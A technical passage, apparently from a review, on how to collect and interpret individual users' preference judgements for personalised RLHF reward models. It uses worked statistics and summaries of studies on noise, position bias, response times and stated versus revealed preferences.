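The 30% error rate is hard to estimate precisely. If a developer checked 50 of Ana's choices of the shorter response against the recorded labels, the estimate would be accurate to about 13 percentage points either way. Her real preference for shorter responses could then be anywhere from 51% to 74%, even if the 42% were exact. Few users would put up with that many checks.

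The other methods can handle some kinds of systematic error, each under its own conditions.

| Method | Errors it can handle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Some annotators are wrong more often than others | Annotators' identities and a model that is already mostly right |
| FA-DPO | Some kinds of pair produce more errors | Features that predict the errors and a model that is already mostly right |
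| SelectiveRM | Wrong labels contradict those of similar responses | An estimate of the flip rate, and mostly right labels among similar responses |
| Bayesian reward model | The reward relies on superficial features | Data in which those features predict choices less well than quality does |

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested another method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins would change a lot after a small change to the model. To create systematic errors, the researchers flipped labels according to length, so that the data appeared to favour shorter responses. The method was more accurate than other robust methods under both random and length-based flips. Again, the researchers had injected the errors, and they judged success against the unaltered labels.

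None of these methods can correct a consistent bias in all of a person's labels without evidence from outside those labels. If Ana always rewards a confident tone because she mistakes it for accuracy, she looks perfectly reliable, similar pairs have matching labels, and a model trained on her choices predicts them well. The developer would need some labels she gave after checking the facts, or choices made in conditions where tone and accuracy don't go together.

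## Collecting choices so that values can be told from context

A bias that affects all of someone's labels looks exactly like a preference. To tell the two apart, a developer can vary the circumstances in which the person chooses. If Ana's answers tend to change when only the order of the responses changes, the order is the likely cause. But each check uses a question, and one person will answer only a limited number.

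### What each change can reveal

| Change to the questions | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair later the same evening | Slips and weak preferences | Moods that last all evening, and whether the person remembered their first answer |
| Repeat a pair on another day | The same, plus changes in mood or taste | Which of these changed the answer |
| Swap the order of the responses | A preference for one side of the screen | Biases unrelated to position |
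| Reword the prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Which wording gives the better answer |
| Ask how strong the preference is | Which answers are most likely to hold | Whether two people mean the same by "much better" |
| Allow "no preference" | Indifference and non-attitudes | Whether the person is indifferent or wants to move on |

One changed answer is weak evidence that context matters, because slips and weak preferences also change answers, so a developer has to compare how often answers change under different conditions. Suppose Carla has no preference about length on average, but the weight she puts on conciseness varies with her mood from evening to evening, with a standard deviation of 1. If she compares a concise and a long response twice, her answers agree 59% of the time within one evening and 50% of the time across two different evenings.

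Now suppose her mood is steady but she favours the left-hand response with log-odds of 1. For two equally good responses, she repeats her choice 61% of the time if they stay in the same places and 39% if the developer swaps them. Slips and weak preferences can't push the true agreement rate below 50%, so a rate that low suggests that position is affecting her choices.

Testing the wording also requires repeats of the original wording, and the two responses must stay the same when the prompt changes.

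A developer who records the strength of each preference and then keeps only the strong ones may lose much of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its model on only 291 of its 673 judgements that favoured one response, because people often reversed their "slightly better" choices. The same rule would remove nearly all the judgements of someone with mild preferences.

"No preference" and "can't tell" should be separate answers, because "no preference" is evidence that the margin is zero, while "can't tell" is no evidence either way. A developer can count each "no preference" as half a label for each response. Suppose Ana picks the concise response in four of ten pairs, picks the long one once, and has no preference in the other five. Counting the ties as halves gives a weight of ln(6.5/3.5) = 0.62. Dropping them, as *ResponseRank* does, gives ln(4/1) = 1.39.

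### A hundred questions for one person

Suppose Ana agrees to answer 100 questions over two evenings a few days apart. On the first evening she judges 50 new pairs. On the second she judges 30 more new pairs, mixed with 20 pairs that the developer picks at random from the first evening. The developer shows ten of the repeated pairs in their original order and ten in reverse.

The concise response comes first in exactly half of the 80 new pairs. This counterbalancing removes the chance correlation between length and side that random shuffling leaves in a small sample, but it is practical for only a few features at once. Using 20 of the 100 questions for repeats raises the standard error of Ana's weights by at most 12%, since √(100/80) is 1.12.

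The repeats give a rough estimate of her agreement rate. If the true rate is a, the standard error from n repeats is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

With a at 70% and 20 repeats, the standard error is 10 percentage points. If Ana gives the same answer to 14 of the 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The best possible accuracy for a model of her choices could then be from chance to about 92%, assuming all pairs are equally hard for her. Halving the standard error would take 80 repeats.

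The estimate therefore has to use data from other people as well. Suppose true agreement rates average 75% across users, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If Ana agrees with herself on 12 of 20 repeats, or 60%, the best estimate is 69%, about 40% of the way from the average to her own figure. Its typical error is 6 points, compared with 10 when using her repeats alone. Like any shrinkage, this makes the estimate worse for people who really are unusual.

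The ten swapped and ten unswapped repeats are too few to reliably detect a single person's side preference. Carla's expected gap between them is 21 points, with a standard error of 22. Her preference is much easier to detect in all 100 answers, because the developer has balanced the sides. She should pick the left-hand response about 73 times, while someone with no side preference would usually pick it between 40 and 60 times. Swapped repeats are more useful for measuring the average position effect across hundreds of users.

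Few ordinary users would answer a hundred questions. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, paid 60 readers $100 each to compare 100 pairs of short literary texts and fill in a survey, which could take two to five hours. Paid participants like these could supply the averages that help estimate ordinary users' preferences.

### Lessons from survey research

Repeating a question in one format can't show how the answers would change in another. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability (consistency under identical conditions) from sensitivity (how much answers change under a different but equally reasonable design). They had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 task designs. Median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between designs, on a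 scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

They also reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, which an earlier project had collected with five versions of the task. The share of tweets that people labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across the versions, roughly half the variation between the models' designs. Individual ratings may have changed more, since opposite changes cancel out in the overall share.

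Asking for a confidence score changed the models' labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labelled hateful by 1.0. A developer who adds a strength scale should check whether it also changes people's choices.

Comparing formats also requires assumptions about noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that every test of whether preferences stay stable between choosing and valuing also tests some assumption about noise. Suppose Ana always prefers response A to response B, but mistakenly chooses B 10% of the time and mistakenly rates B higher 25% of the time. A would then win more often in her choices than in her ratings, although her preference never changes. Repeating questions within each format would show how noisy each one is.

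According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they instruct annotators, what form the answers take and how they check those answers, and their technical reports often don't give reasons for these decisions.

### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose in the way the model assumes, whereas most methods adjust the model to fit people's choices. Participants learned the scoring rules of a grid game in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then compared short clips of its route.

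The researchers considered two main models of how people choose. Under "partial return", people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. Under "regret", they prefer the clip with fewer bad decisions. If the vehicle in one clip collects a coin while driving away from its destination, and the vehicle in the other heads straight for its destination without reaching it, people would prefer the first clip under partial return and the second under regret.

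Each of the three interventions had a control group. The first displayed each clip's points or regret on the screen. The second trained people to calculate one of these and use it to choose. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
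|---|---|---|---|
| Show the points or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

The tests treated each label as a separate observation, but each group had only nine or ten people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to transfer because calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

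Choices that fit a preference model better did not always produce a better reward. Training people to use partial return brought their choices closer to that model, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. After regret training and a change of game, people's choices were no closer to the regret model, yet the learned rewards improved. In most other cases, the fit and the learned rewards improved together.

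Such an intervention may remove error or teach people to answer as the algorithm expects, depending on what they are trying to express. Here everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could check the learned reward against them, and an improvement meant that some error had gone. There are no known rules for checking a model of Ana's own preferences. If a developer tells her to ignore length, her choices will fit a model without length better, whether or not she values short answers. A fairer check would be to train a model on her instructed choices and see whether it predicts what she picks weeks later, when the question is neutral.

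The interventions may also matter less for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference data for language models concerns single responses, for which the models of choice largely coincide.

### Response times

A quick answer may indicate a strong preference. In the drift–diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. With the threshold set at 1 and a preference of strength v, the model predicts

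share choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

average decision time = tanh(v) / v

| Strength v | Share choosing the preferred option | Average decision time (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the preference strength from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but halves the response time. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong. They also take almost no extra effort to collect, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out.

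Real annotation times have been less useful. *ResponseRank* compares the speed of each answer only with that of other answers by the same annotator, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the quicker ones. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With real times from MultiPref, it performed poorly, perhaps because those times included the time spent rating several qualities and writing justifications.

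Stated strength raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.414). Agreement between annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but that signal doesn't exist for a single user, and other people's agreement can't show how strongly Ana feels.

### Reasons for a choice

A person's reason for a choice can rule out many explanations of it at once. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and assume that the others didn't. They then create extra preference pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the label. If two options differ in six features and the person mentions one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five.

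In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, this method produced more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. People who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration than people who only chose. Judging every feature separately took longer. But participants chose between mushrooms using scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew the right reasons for their choices. If Carla picks a response because it is on the left but says she liked its brevity, the method will copy her mistake into every extra pair.

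In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM by rating how much qualities such as helpfulness had influenced them. These ratings closely followed how helpful or factual people thought the response was, but had little connection with measurable features such as length. People also gave similar reasons across conversations. That consistency makes the reasons useful for learning how someone describes good answers, but it doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices.

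### Statements and choices

Chen and colleagues also compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated responses. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of several qualities out of 100. Most considered nearly everything important, with averages of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factual accuracy. The survey did not include length, yet length had the strongest association with response ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100.

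Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When the researchers used features of the text, such as how many numbers and names it contained as a sign of factual content, they detected no match on average. When they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the response, people gave higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about. A weak link between stated priorities and choices can therefore come from a poor measure of what people meant by those priorities.

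Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Adding such requests to a shared model raised its accuracy on hidden choices by 0.13 percentage points from 65.8%, which tied for the largest gain from any personal information. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable gain. Switching to a better shared model, without any personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

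Chung and colleagues report a larger advantage for choices. A model fitted to some of each reader's choices predicted 75.8% of the rest, compared with 62.4% for the best model that used survey answers. But they tested the choice-based model after each of ten passes through the training data, on only ten pairs each time, and kept the best result. Ten independent rounds of guessing would produce a best score of 74% on average. Successive passes aren't independent, so keeping the best result probably inflated the score by less than this, but 75.8% is still not a reliable estimate.

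Simpler baselines came much closer. A logistic regression fitted to a reader's own choices also reached about 62%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 61.4% when given the reader's survey answers and demographics, and the same score when given a profile that a language model had written from 90 of the reader's choices. There is no test of o4-mini without information about the reader, so we can't tell how much of either score reflects tastes that most readers share.

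Choices force trade-offs. Ana can say she wants answers that are both thorough and brief, but she has to pick one when the two conflict. Choices can also reveal influences she has never noticed. Statements let her say what she wants away from the distractions of a particular screen, and ask for something none of the responses offers. She can also say that she doesn't want flattery, even if she tends to pick flattering answers.

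That last example shows a problem with judging statements by how well they predict choices. If Ana's choices favour flattery but she says she doesn't want it, her statement will fail the test in the very case where it could correct the reward. A better test would be to have her use two models for some time, one that follows her statements and one that follows her choices, and then ask which she prefers. Even then, a preference for the flattering model would need checking against something other than her immediate approval.

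Users seem willing to supply both kinds of evidence. In *PRISM-X*, people rated personalisation based on explicit judgements or statements 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. Behaviour was also a poor substitute for asking people which model they preferred. The model that someone spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four models.

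### Choosing the next question

A developer who can ask Ana only a few questions can choose each one to reduce the uncertainty about her weights as much as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats this as a problem of experimental design, in which the developer also chooses which annotator to ask. With one user, the developer chooses only the question and when to ask it.

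Selecting questions by uncertainty tends to favour close pairs, where context has the most influence. A side preference of 1 raises the chance of picking the left-hand response from 50% to 73% when the responses are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% when the left-hand one is better by 3. A system that selects close pairs therefore needs to be especially careful to balance which response appears on the left. It should also include some obvious pairs, which help to separate slips from weak preferences.

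### Whether better collection produces a better personal model

None of these studies shows that collecting choices in a better way produces a better personalised reward model for real users. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Peng and colleagues improved learned rewards, but their participants were applying rules they had just learned. Chen and colleagues used real preferences, but they analysed data that others had collected, so they couldn't test a different way of asking people to choose.

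Their results suggest why short histories fail. People differed reliably in how much they rewarded length, but weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02 on average across all features. Simulations with realistic differences between people gave similarly low correlations. With a median of six conversations per person, the differences were too small to measure for each individual.

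A direct test would randomly assign people to answer either 100 new pairs or 80 new pairs and 20 repeats, then fit a personal model to each person's answers. Weeks later, both groups would make further choices to test the models, with the order balanced. With 50 test questions per person, the study would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy, even if everyone were equally predictable.
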